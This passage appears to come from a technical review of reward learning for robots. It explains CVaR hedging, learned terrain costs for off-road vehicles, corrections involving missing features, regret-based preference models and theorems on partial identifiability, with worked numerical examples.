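In TrashBot, the average of the sampled rewards gave about equal weight to picking up trash and being in the white area. Under equal weights, a robot that spends all 100 steps in the white area earns 100 units without picking up any trash, and collecting 8.4 pieces adds only 8.4 more. Many of the individual rewards, however, had a negative weight on the white area, so under those a robot loses reward by staying there and can make up the loss by collecting trash. Requiring a policy to do reasonably well under all the rewards therefore creates a stronger incentive to collect trash.

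The best-fit reward put most of its weight on trash and a small positive weight on the white area. Javed and colleagues suspect that the policy trained on it got stuck at a local maximum, where it earned reward mostly by staying in the white area. If so, the failure came partly from the policy search. The trash lies in the white area, and the hedging policy collected more of it and spent less time in the gray area, so it would probably have scored higher even on the best-fit reward. TrashBot shows that an ambiguous reward can be hard to optimise well, but it is weaker evidence that the best-fit reward preferred the wrong behaviour.

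In Reacher, the clearer case, every sampled reward gave the target a strongly positive weight, but the weight on the circle ranged from −1 to 1. No demonstration entered the circle, so its feature was always zero and the comparisons could not constrain its weight, just as Alice's formula could not constrain the value of lava. Both the best-fit reward and the average reward happened to give the circle a positive weight.

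To hedge, Javed and colleagues used conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases. The program adds up a policy's reward under each of the 20 sampled rewards and sorts the totals. With the setting used for Reacher, which counts the worst 10%, CVaR is the average of the lowest two. The policy then maximises

λ × average over all rewards + (1 − λ) × CVaR

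where λ was 0.15 in Reacher. Suppose the 20 weights on the circle run from −0.9 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Their average is 0.05, and the two lowest average −0.85. Leaving aside the reward for the target, the two policies would score:

| Steps in circle | Average | CVaR | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4 | 1.4 | −24.1 | −20.3 |
| 1.7 | 0.1 | −1.4 | −1.2 |

On the average alone, entering the circle looks slightly profitable. The combined score makes it very costly.

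McKinney and colleagues found that averaging five neural rewards kept a simulated agent out of an unvisited room. Averaging was less effective here. It reduced the time in the circle from 28.4 steps to 13.5, and the arm stayed at the target almost as long as with hedging. But when the average weight was positive, the reward gave the arm no incentive to go around the circle.

Hedging doesn't show whether the circle is dangerous, and if it were harmless, every detour would be wasted. Hedging also depends on having a feature that marks the circle. Without one, all 20 rewards would have ignored the circle, and the worst case would have been no different from the average.

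Someone also has to decide how cautious the robot should be. In another experiment, Javed and colleagues gave a robot fixed beliefs about some gray ground on the way to its goal: a 70% chance that crossing it was worth 40 or 50, and a 5% chance that it was worth −500. The average was 5, so a robot with a high λ drove straight through, while one with a low λ took a longer path around. At λ = 0, training became unstable, and the policy had a worse average and a worse CVaR than at λ = 0.2. For TrashBot, the researchers reported that a λ of 0.8 worked best, which they could identify because they knew what the robot was supposed to do. All of these experiments were in simulation.

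### Crusher and its demonstrators

Driving provides many more demonstrations. The vehicle's sensors fill in a grid map of the surroundings, the learned cost function assigns a cost to each cell, and a planner chooses the route with the lowest total cost.

*Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) describes learning such costs for Crusher, a large vehicle that can cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Operators drove it by remote control for about 3 kilometres in total. The program repeatedly plans the lowest-cost route under the current costs and compares it with the route a person drove. It then lowers the cost of the terrain types on the person's route and raises the cost of those on the planned route.

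Silver and colleagues found that this rule could set the cost of terrain too low even when people had driven on it. If a person crosses a uniform field of grass on a path of 12 cells when the lowest-cost path covers 10, every update contains two more reductions than increases. The longer path has a higher total cost whatever positive cost is given to grass, so the program keeps lowering the cost of grass. In one example, this prevented the planner from reproducing another demonstration. The researchers rescaled the updates so that reductions and increases carried equal weight, which raised the cost of grass by about 12% and let the planner reproduce the other demonstration.

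The learned cost of trees was too low because people drove a little too close to them during demonstrations. To correct this, the researchers let the program shift each demonstration sideways, within a narrow corridor, to the lowest-cost path it could find. In their example, this tripled the average cost of trees. Corridors that were too wide smoothed away useful detail and made predictions worse.

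A third error came from the planner. Crusher has a global planner that finds a route to the goal and a local planner that chooses the next movement within the limits of the vehicle's steering. Silver and colleagues learned one cost function with the global planner and others with the local planner, then compared them on the vehicle in more than 150 kilometres of driving. Each figure is the average number of times the vehicle made a safety stop between two waypoints:

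| Cost function | Safety stops |
|---|---|
| Tuned by hand over three years | 0.027 |
| Learned with the global planner | 0.054 |
| Learned with the local planner | 0.034 |
| Learned with the local planner, after adjusting the demonstrations to its abilities | 0.030 |

The first two rates come to about 8 and 16 stops over the 295 stretches in the test. The difference was statistically significant, and the vehicle with the globally learned costs also drove faster and turned less. Those costs were high enough for the global planner to avoid obstacles, but the local planner needed higher ones. The other two learned functions did not differ significantly from the hand-tuned one in safety stops.

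Learning from demonstrations still took less work than hand-tuning. Engineers had made 145 changes to the structure of the hand-tuned function and more than 300 to its parameters, while collecting the demonstrations took a few hours. Crusher also drove more than 600 kilometres in monitored field tests on widely varied terrain, using costs learned from example routes that experts had drawn on overhead images and other aerial data. Most of the documented errors involve imperfect demonstrations or mismatched planners, so they provide less evidence about how learned costs handle kinds of obstacles that nobody had demonstrated avoiding.

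### Places that neither drivers nor planners visited

*Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) used far more data. Thirteen people drove a modified golf cart along footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England, over a year. The researchers extracted over 25,000 routes, each about 15 metres long, from more than 120 kilometres of driving. A neural network learned to turn laser measurements of height into a cost map.

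On held-out data, the learned costs predicted the drivers' routes better than the hand-written costs used on the team's vehicles. The researchers also drew artificial routes that ran into obstacles and set the cost limit low enough to reject all of them. At that limit, the best network wrongly rejected 20.6% of the routes people had driven, compared with 44.1% for the hand-written costs.

But every learned map blurred the costs around obstacles. People mostly drive down the middle of a path, so the network learned to recognise open path much better than the edges of walls and posts. Wulfmeier and colleagues proposed asking experts about the states the robot reaches, or training on artificial collisions as well as real driving.

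A second paper explains why more of the same driving may not help. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, point out that the training signal for each cell of the map is

drivers' visits − planner's expected visits

If a driver crosses a cell and the planner does not, the signal is 1 and the cell's reward rises. In the opposite case, the signal is −1 and the reward falls. For a flight of stairs that neither approaches, the signal is 0. The network still gives the stairs a cost, but only by generalizing from cells that did produce a signal. If the laser readings from a shallow flight of stairs resemble those from a slope, the network may treat the stairs as a slope.

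Training can also assign too high a cost to ground that nobody demonstrated. The learned maps in this paper showed extra obstacles from about 13 metres ahead of the vehicle, which was the length of the demonstrated routes. Only the planner's routes went farther, so training raised the costs there. The researchers see the length of the demonstrated routes as a way to set how far ahead to trust the vehicle's sensors.

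To fix this, the researchers first trained the network to reproduce a hand-written cost map, which provides a target for every cell, and then trained it on the demonstrations. The rule behind the map marks a cell as blocked if the laser points in it span too great a height. It wrongly blocks slopes and underpasses, and it can mark stairs as passable. After both stages of training, the network treated the slopes in the researchers' examples as passable and the stairs as blocked, so the demonstrations had corrected some of the rule's mistakes. Its predicted routes were also closer to the drivers' routes, with an average distance measure of 0.182, compared with 0.218 without the first stage and 0.286 for the rule alone.

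The evidence on stairs, slopes and underpasses consists of a few example maps that the researchers judged by eye. Both Milton Keynes papers used recorded data, and no vehicle drove using the learned costs.

*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) uses positive-unlabeled learning, which here means treating driven ground as good and all other ground as unknown. This avoids assuming that a place is bad because nobody drove there. The researchers trained a long-range planner on 1,130 kilometres of recorded GPS tracks and tested it on a Warthog, a wheeled off-road robot. The planner's routes came within 5.5% of the length of human ones, but length alone does not show whether a route avoided every hazard.

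### Traffic cones in the snow

Some researchers aim to learn from much less driving. *Learning Autonomy* (2025) reports a planner that learns complex off-road behaviour from 5 to 10 minutes of driving. But Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), using a full-scale all-terrain vehicle, found in *TravSUITE* that even several hours of driving can leave out an ordinary object.

Researchers trained a network on about four hours of expert driving at two sites in all four seasons, using the difference between where the driver went and where the planner went. The data contained no traffic cones, and when the researchers put cones on a trail, the planner's route went straight through them. A hand-designed cost function, whose weights they had tuned on the demonstrations, did not distinguish the cones clearly enough from the tall vegetation beside them.

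The vehicle avoided the cones once the planner used CVaR. For each cell, the network predicts a range of possible costs and the probability of each. CVaR is the average of only the highest of these costs, and the planner uses it in place of the overall average. For example, if the network gives a cone a 70% chance of costing 1 and a 30% chance of costing 10, the cone's average cost is 3.7. If the grass beside the trail has a predicted cost of 5 with 100% probability, a planner that uses the average drives over the cone. The highest 20% of the cone's possible costs are all 10, so a planner that uses CVaR at that setting drives onto the grass. This method uses one network to represent uncertainty about each cell, whereas Javed and colleagues compared whole policies under 20 separate rewards.

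On a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres, a safety operator intervened twice without CVaR and once with it. The results table lists no collisions with CVaR. It attributes both interventions without CVaR to collisions, though the text mentions only one. Average speed fell from 4.79 to 4.49 metres per second with CVaR. With so few events, the counts are weak evidence that CVaR makes driving safer in general. The planned routes around the cones are better evidence of how CVaR works, since the costs changed in the right place.

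Triest and colleagues also dealt with ground that the sensors could not see. A simpler network gave a low cost to vegetation outside the camera's view, and the vehicle drove towards it and got stuck in a dead end. They also trained their main network on inpainting, which means using the sensor data collected so far to predict the map the vehicle would have after driving farther. This required no additional demonstrations, and the network correctly inferred that the hidden area was probably hard to cross. On recorded drives at the first test site, inpainting reduced the distance between planned and human routes from 1.77 to 1.39.

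Inpainting teaches the network what usually lies behind the visible ground, so it cannot supply the cost of an object that never appears in the recordings. For such objects the vehicle depends on CVaR, which helps only if the network's prediction includes high costs as well as low ones. If the network confidently mistook a cone for a tuft of grass, it would predict only low costs, and CVaR would not correct the mistake. The researchers call their treatment of uncertainty rudimentary and suggest that a more principled one might handle unfamiliar objects better.

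The vehicle also gives high costs more weight when it drives fast and less when it makes little progress, which helps it get moving again when too much caution has stopped it. But if it stopped in front of an unfamiliar obstacle, the same rule would gradually make it more likely to drive over the obstacle.

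## What human teachers leave out or judge differently

Many errors in learned navigation costs came from ground that nobody had driven on or near. A learned reward can also be wrong about behaviour that people did give feedback on, because every method of fitting a reward to feedback assumes something about how people teach, and people often teach differently.

### Pushes that change several features

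When a person pushes a robot to correct its motion, the usual learning rule adjusts the weight of every feature the push changed, as if the person had intended every change. Few people push a seven-jointed arm that precisely. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) asked 12 people to correct one named feature of an arm's motion, such as its height above the table, and noticed that people tended to change other features by accident.

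In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues use a one-feature rule like the one Losey and colleagues tested. They update only the weight of the feature that changed most, so a push that lowers a mug and tilts it slightly does not change the weight on tilt. A person who wanted both changes would have to push twice. The researchers cite a 2018 study by Andrea Bajcsy and others, which showed that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time.

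This rule still assumes that the feature the person meant to correct is on the robot's list.

### Pushes about something the robot cannot represent

In the main example of the 2018 paper, a person pushes the arm because it is passing too close to their body. The robot's reward has no feature for distance to people. But the push also lowers the arm a little, so the usual rule raises the weight on closeness to the table, and the arm moves down instead of away from the person.

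Bobu and colleagues use the person's effort as a clue. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it down. If they push mostly sideways and the arm happens to drop, they probably wanted something else. The program works out the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

fit = k / (2 × (size of actual push² − size of gentlest push²))

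Here k is the number of dimensions of the push. In a simplified example, the push has two dimensions, sideways and down, and the robot's only feature is height above the table. A push of 3 units sideways and 1 unit down has a squared size of 10. A push of 1 unit straight down, with a squared size of 1, would have lowered the arm just as much, so the fit is 2 / (2 × (10 − 1)), or about 0.11. If the person had pushed 1 unit down and only 0.2 units sideways, the fit would be 25.

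The program converts the fit into a probability p that the push was about a feature on the list, and scales the update by it. In simplified form, with α as the step size:

new weights = old weights + α × p × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

With p at 0.1, a push that would have added 0.3 to a weight adds only 0.03.

The researchers calibrated p using recorded pushes from the 12 people, each of whom had intervened once while the arm carried a cup along a fixed path. They varied which features the program included, and the fit was significantly higher when the program included the feature the person was correcting. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the included ones, so under the usual rule the program would have learned something false from them.

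Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it was learning. It carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks the robot lacked the feature that participants had to correct. Everyone saw the wrong path and the intended one beforehand, so they all had the same goal. Discounting poorly fitting pushes kept the arm significantly closer to the intended behaviour when the feature was missing, but made no significant difference when it was available.

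Participants also reported less unintended learning with discounting, but they rated the two rules about equally for completing the task and understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because an arm that ignores a push to straighten the cup still carries it at an angle.

### Demonstrations that fit the wrong feature

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to full demonstrations. They start from the usual assumption that better trajectories are exponentially more likely, and add a number β for how closely the demonstrator seems to follow the reward:

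P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × R(trajectory))

At β = 0, every trajectory is equally likely. Suppose a person chooses between two paths with rewards of 1 and 0 under some set of weights, and takes the worse one. The probability of that choice is about 0.00005 if β is 10 and 0.5 if β is 0, so under those weights the choice is evidence for a low β. If only a low β can explain a demonstration under every set of weights, the robot probably lacks a feature.

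Twelve people guided a real robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf down to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were efficiency of movement, distance to the table and distance to the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Feature on the list? | Inference from one demonstration | Inference from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Correct with high confidence in 10 of 12 cases | Correct, with lower confidence |
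| Avoid their own body | No | Low confidence in every set of weights | Low confidence |
| Avoid their own body, from another starting point | No | "Avoid the laptop" with high confidence in some cases, low confidence in others | Low confidence, slightly favouring the laptop |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | No clear answer | Correct, with reasonable confidence |

From the second starting point, some paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop. The laptop feature explained those demonstrations well, so the robot could not detect that anything was missing. At a table without a laptop, nothing it had learned would make it keep coffee away from the person.

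The table task produced the opposite error. The robot had the right feature, but a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt to optimise it. The feature adds up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path drops straight down and then moves along just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which probably seemed better to them.

Bobu and colleagues point out that a low β can result from either a missing feature or a wrong model of how people choose, and that their method cannot tell which. They also expect these problems to be harder to detect with a more flexible reward, because some setting of its parameters will explain almost any single demonstration. This limits the method's use with neural rewards, which are highly flexible.

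### Teaching the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* adds a step in which the robot asks the person to teach it a missing feature when its existing features explain a correction poorly. The person gives feature traces by moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance to a laptop, they start with the arm directly above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeat this in several directions.

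The feature's value should fall steadily along each trace, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 741 ordered pairs. The program fits a small neural network to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the feature's value in place of reward. It also treats all starts as having the same value, and all ends as having the same value, to put different traces on the same scale. The network becomes a new feature, and the program returns to the original push to set the new feature's weight.

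Traces cover places that demonstrations usually miss. Every trace about the laptop starts with the cup above the laptop, a position that a good demonstration never includes.

Bobu and colleagues first tested this on a real seven-jointed arm with an expert teacher. In each of three tasks, they gave the robot one of the two relevant features and it had to learn the other. They compared the method with inverse reinforcement learning, which fitted a neural network to demonstrations and had the known features as extra inputs. The reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward for every number of traces or demonstrations tested. With ten of each, it also led to better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions.

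Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer to the true ones than an untrained network was, and not significantly worse than the experts' features. Rewards built on the participants' features still beat rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. However, the experts had supplied the corrections that set the weights, so the participants taught only part of each reward.

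The researchers also told participants which feature to teach. A person who pushes a robot's arm away on instinct may not be able to name what bothered them, and Bobu and colleagues note that something as abstract as comfort would be hard to demonstrate. Misleading correlations also made it difficult to train networks on the full raw input, which combined the positions of the joints and objects with the orientation of the hand. The researchers reported results for networks that received only positions or only orientations, so someone had to know which kind of input the feature depended on.

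*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) applies traces to learning from demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately before demonstrating the whole task, so the demonstrations only have to show how to balance the features.

### Neglect that looks like indifference

A robot can have every feature it needs and still give one of them the wrong weight. In the cup-carrying example from Merker and colleagues, the demonstrator's distance from the laptop varies. Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers from this variation that the distance matters little, so the robot later carries coffee close to the laptop.

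Their model gives each feature its own β, which stands for how much attention the demonstrator paid to it:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁ × w₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × w₂ × feature₂ + …)

Only the product of β and w affects the probability of a demonstration. A person who cares about the laptop but ignores it while demonstrating might have w = 1 and β = 0. Someone who would notice the laptop but does not care about it might have w = 0 and β = 1. Both products are 0, so the two people produce the same distribution of demonstrations, and the robot cannot distinguish between them by collecting more.

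The robot can at least work out which features to ask about. If people attend to a feature, its value varies little from one demonstration to the next. The researchers simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied across samples of ten demonstrations. The robot's program compares the variance in a person's demonstrations with these records. If the person was equally likely beforehand to attend to a feature or ignore it, and the observed variance is four times as likely when people ignore it, there is an 80% chance that the person ignored it.

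People's demonstrations also vary freely in features unrelated to the task, so a language model first removes the features it classifies as irrelevant. The robot then states which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When refitting the weights, the program assumes a high β for that feature and a low β for the others in the new demonstrations. It assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations.

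In simulation, a program gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, then up to five that focused on whatever the robot asked about. The robot generally recovered the reward faster when it used the variance test to choose its questions than when it asked about random features. It had little to gain when the program had ignored height above the table, because demonstrations that did well on the other three features happened to do well on height too. The variance test kept its advantage when the researchers added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractors.

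The study with people used a real Franka arm and 12 participants. They knew all four goals: keep the mug upright, stay low, and avoid both the laptop and people. The robot asked for demonstrations in one of three ways. It gave no guidance, performed the task as it currently understood it, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Merker and colleagues added each person's demonstrations to a fixed starting set and measured the change in true reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range among the test trajectories:

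| Request | Change in true reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot performs the task first | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

The differences are statistically significant but small, and they depend on the refitting step. When the researchers weighted all features equally in the demonstrations that followed a named feature, the change was −0.017, no better than with the other kinds of request. When they applied the special weighting to all three kinds of request, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature helped mainly by guiding how the program used the new demonstrations.

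Participants' behaviour became more variable on the features the robot had not named, which shows that they responded to the request. But they understood "uncertain about distance to the laptop" in two ways. Some showed a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others moved as far away as they could.

The robot also always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen it in advance. The study therefore tested the robot's request but not the variance test, which has so far been tried only on simulated neglect.

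### Comparisons aimed at the neglected feature

Asking for more demonstrations adds work for a person who already struggled to show everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead have the robot generate pairs of trajectories and ask the person which is better.

The program estimates a range of plausible weights from the demonstrations, then adjusts it. It keeps the estimates for well-taught features, discards those for neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks the person about the pair whose answer should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. Most of that uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so the two options in each pair tend to differ in those. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

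With simulated people, adjusting the starting range gave 13.0% more true reward than the standard method after five comparisons, and 11.3% more after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons.

When only one feature needed work, telling the simulated person what to focus on made the results peak early and then get worse. The method limits the length of the weight vector to 1, so if the laptop's weight grows from 0.5 to 0.9, the maximum combined length of the other weights falls from 0.87 to 0.44. The simulated person never gave an answer that would have stopped this shift, because an answer about the laptop alone doesn't show how to trade it off against keeping the cup upright.

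Twelve real participants watched simulated trajectories of an arm with a mug and gave ten answers per task. Adjusting the starting range and naming the feature each improved the learned reward significantly, and doing both improved it more. People also found the questions easier to answer when the robot named the feature, but one participant was unsure how much to prioritise that feature over everything else. The same gap caused the decline in simulation. As in the Franka study, the researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features.

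Answering questions was much less physically demanding than guiding an arm. Participants rated its physical demand at 3.8, while a separate group who gave demonstrations in the Franka study rated theirs at 31.7. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant.

The comparisons used animations because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm near people would be unsafe. Filtering out the dangerous trajectories would have left only acceptable behaviour to compare, and Merker and colleagues note that rewards fitted to such data score bad behaviour too highly.

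### Judging decisions instead of adding up reward

Flipped labels and misleading camera angles produce wrong answers, but people who see a clip clearly and answer carefully can also judge it by a different standard from the one the reward model assumes. The usual method of fitting a reward function assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also consider the robot's situation at the start and end of a clip.

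One of their examples compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the usual formula predicts that people will prefer the first.

The alternative is to judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results:

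regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end)

A robot might be five steps from its goal and lose 1 point per step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away. Both clips contain −2 points of reward, so the usual formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. The best possible total from the start is −5. After two steps towards the goal, the best remaining total is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away, it is −7, so the regret is 4. If people choose by regret, the same exponential formula gives the clip moving towards the goal a 98% chance of being chosen.

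Knox and colleagues tested this by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the score by smaller amounts. The researchers first taught the workers these rules as sums of money, so the study had real human judgments and a known true reward. They removed people who scored poorly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

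Regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward did, but neither predicted individual answers well. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which means they typically gave the choices people made a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. When the difference in summed reward between two clips was held constant, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

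With about 18 to 90 answers, rewards fitted with the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the summed-reward formula. With about 180 or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons only to help the summed-reward formula. Without those comparisons, it produced driving worse than random movement.

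They also ran the comparison on 100 random grids with synthetic answers, using each formula both to generate answers and to learn from them. The regret formula did better at every dataset size. This suggests that answers based on regret contain more useful information, but only the experiment with workers is evidence about how people judge.

If people judge clips by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward, the program learns the advantage, which is the negative of the regret from a single step, and treats it as a reward. This happens because the advantage summed over a clip takes the place of summed reward in the usual formula. Several of the same researchers examined this mistake in a later paper.

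In the example, the true reward is −1 for every step. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, so a robot that maximises the advantage still heads for the goal. But comparing clips of equal length cannot show whether a constant has been added to the value of every step, so the program may learn 1.5 and −0.5 instead. A step back and a step forward then earn 1 point together, and the robot can collect points forever by going back and forth without reaching the goal. Imitation learning with an always-positive reward had produced the same detours. Knox and colleagues report that the summed-reward formula did extremely badly in tasks like this, which can end at different times, until they added a workaround.

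The advantage also depends on the surroundings. If someone moves the goal, a reward of −1 per step remains correct, but the learned advantages are still higher for steps towards the old location.

One drawback of regret is that it assumes people can recognise the best decision, which is harder in tasks they know little about. Calculating it also requires the best achievable total under every reward the program considers, so the researchers approximated these totals from a set of policies prepared in advance. They tested it with people on one small grid, and the calculation would be harder for a robot arm, which moves continuously.

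### Options the person never had

Reward learning treats a demonstration or correction as a choice, so the program needs to know what else the person could have chosen. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when the program assumes the wrong set of options.

Suppose a person can steer a robot along either of two long paths. One crosses two cells of lava and the other crosses five, and the person chooses the first. There is also a short route without lava, but the person has no way to steer the robot onto it. For simplicity, let lava be the only thing that affects reward. The table gives the probability of the person's choice under different assumptions:

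| Options the program assumes | Lava worth −1 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two the person had | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| The chosen path and the short route | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| All three | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

If the program assumes the right options, the person's choice is strong evidence that lava is bad. If it leaves out the path with five cells and includes the short route, the person seems to have gone out of their way to cross lava, and the program infers that lava is good. If it assumes all three options, it wrongly infers that lava hardly matters, though a robot would probably do less harm with this error.

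Freedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated grids with lava and a simulated person. They sorted the errors by how the assumed options overlapped with the real ones, and by whether the best option was available to the person. Some kinds of error neither helped nor harmed on average. The results were worst when the best option was among the assumed options but unavailable to the person, and the assumed options also left out some of the person's real ones, as in the second row of the table.

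## Why an accurate reward can still produce bad behaviour

A learned reward can fail even when the teacher makes no mistakes and the program assumes the right set of options, as happened with Tien and colleagues' spinning arm. Several theorems explain how, and the simplest case involves only two features.

### Two features that move together

Take a robot that wipes a table with a cloth. Its learned reward is a weighted sum of two features, the grams of dirt removed and the number of strokes:

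R = w₁ × dirt + w₂ × strokes

In every clip that people compare, each stroke happens to remove one gram, so the two features are always equal. If clip A has 5 of each and clip B has 3 of each, then

R(A) − R(B) = w₁ × (5 − 3) + w₂ × (5 − 3) = 2 × (w₁ + w₂)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, so the predicted probability depends only on the sum of the weights. Weights of (3, −1) and (−1, 3) both add up to 2, so both give a probability of 0.98 that the person prefers A. They have the same loss on every comparison in the data and the same test accuracy, even though the first pair rewards dirt removal and penalises strokes and the second does the reverse.

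A robot that optimises the reward can also try behaviour in which the features differ:

| Behaviour | Dirt | Strokes | Score with (3, −1) | Score with (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Clip B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Long strokes over dirt | 8 | 2 | 22 | −2 |
| Rubbing a clean patch | 0 | 8 | −8 | 24 |

More clips from the same source would give a more precise estimate of the sum of the weights, but the split between them would remain just as uncertain. A comparison that included rubbing a clean patch would immediately distinguish the two rewards.

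The fitting program has to return some pair of weights, and which pair it returns depends on details that have nothing to do with the teacher. If both weights start at zero and the program follows the gradient of the loss, they always change by the same amount, because the features are equal, and they end at (1, 1). This reward correctly ranks the long strokes, which score 10, above the rubbing, which scores 8. But a robot that rubs the clean patch 12 times scores 12, which is more than the long strokes score.

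### What unlimited answers would settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what each kind of feedback leaves undetermined about the reward, even with infinite data. A reward is partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a set of candidate functions instead of a single one.

If people compare all possible stretches of behaviour, of every length, and answer as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, their answers determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the environment. For the wiping robot, those stretches would include rubbing a clean patch, so the ambiguity in that example comes from the choice of clips, not from comparisons themselves. If people compare only whole trajectories, their answers also leave potential shaping undetermined, but this does not change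 which policy is best.

A teacher who never makes mistakes gives less information than one whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. How often people choose the better clip shows how much better it is, while perfect answers show only which clip is better. This matters when outcomes are uncertain. For example, suppose a safe route is worth 1, and a risky route is worth 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. The risky route is better because it averages 1.5. A learned reward that replaced the 3 with 1.5 would keep the outcomes in the same order, but the risky route would then average 0.75 and the safe route would look better.

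Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can also matter in another. Suppose a demonstrator's robot skids on a wet floor and is equally likely to end up on the left or right of a corridor. A reward of 1 for either side averages 1, and so does a reward of 3 for the left and −1 for the right, so both fit the demonstrations equally well. On a floor that sends the robot right 90% of the time, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages −0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action has different effects in the two environments, a reward that fits perfect demonstrations in the first can have any average value in the second. The result holds only for rewards that depend on where the robot ends up, and it is relevant to robots that learn in a simulator and then work elsewhere.

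All of this assumes that the program has the right model of the teacher. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who pay varying attention to the reward and also lean towards one option by default:

log-odds of choosing A = attention × (R(A) − R(B)) + lean towards A

If people choose A 73% of the time, the log-odds of choosing A are about 1. With attention at 1, a reward difference of 1 and no lean would produce this result, but so would a reward difference of −1 and a lean of 2 toward A. When the lean can vary freely from pair to pair, any reward fits the comparisons. Collecting more answers or using a larger network doesn't help identify the correct one.

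### Small average error, large regret

Nobody collects unlimited data, so engineers need to know how accurate a reward must be before a robot can safely optimise it. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, measure the damage by regret. Knox and colleagues applied that word to single clips. Here it describes a whole policy and runs from 0 to 1:

regret = (best true reward − policy's true reward) / (best true reward − worst true reward)

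The expected error of a learned reward is its average distance from the true reward over the data, divided by the true reward's range. Here, a data distribution is safe if every learned reward with an expected error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

Their positive result is that data containing every action in every state, however rarely, are safe for a small enough ε. As the error shrinks towards zero, the learned reward has to approach the true one everywhere, and eventually the two share the same best policies. With γ as the discount, it is enough that

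ε < ((1 − γ) / √2) × (range of total reward / range of reward per step) × (share of the rarest action in the data) × L

The product of the first two factors is at most 0.71. If there were a million state-action pairs, all equally common in the data, and the regret limit were 0.1, ε would have to be below 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues show that this requirement is tight to within a factor of √2.

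At an average error that people could achieve in practice, a learned reward does not guarantee low regret. Data are unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the states and actions it visits make up less than ε of the data. A learned reward can give those states and actions the highest reward found anywhere, which makes the policy optimal under the learned reward, while the average error stays below ε.

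A robot arm that puts plates on a shelf in one of three ways shows how extreme the gap can be:

| Action | Share of data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the plate | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Slide the plate | 39.9% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Throw the plate | 0.1% | 0 | 1.5 |

Throws make up 0.001 of the data and the learned reward is off by 1.5 on them, so its expected error is 0.0015. It correctly orders 99.6% of comparisons between two different actions drawn from these data. But the policy that maximises it throws every plate, for a regret of 1, the highest possible. A thousand clips from this source have a 37% chance of containing no throws, in which case the learned value for throwing is entirely extrapolated.

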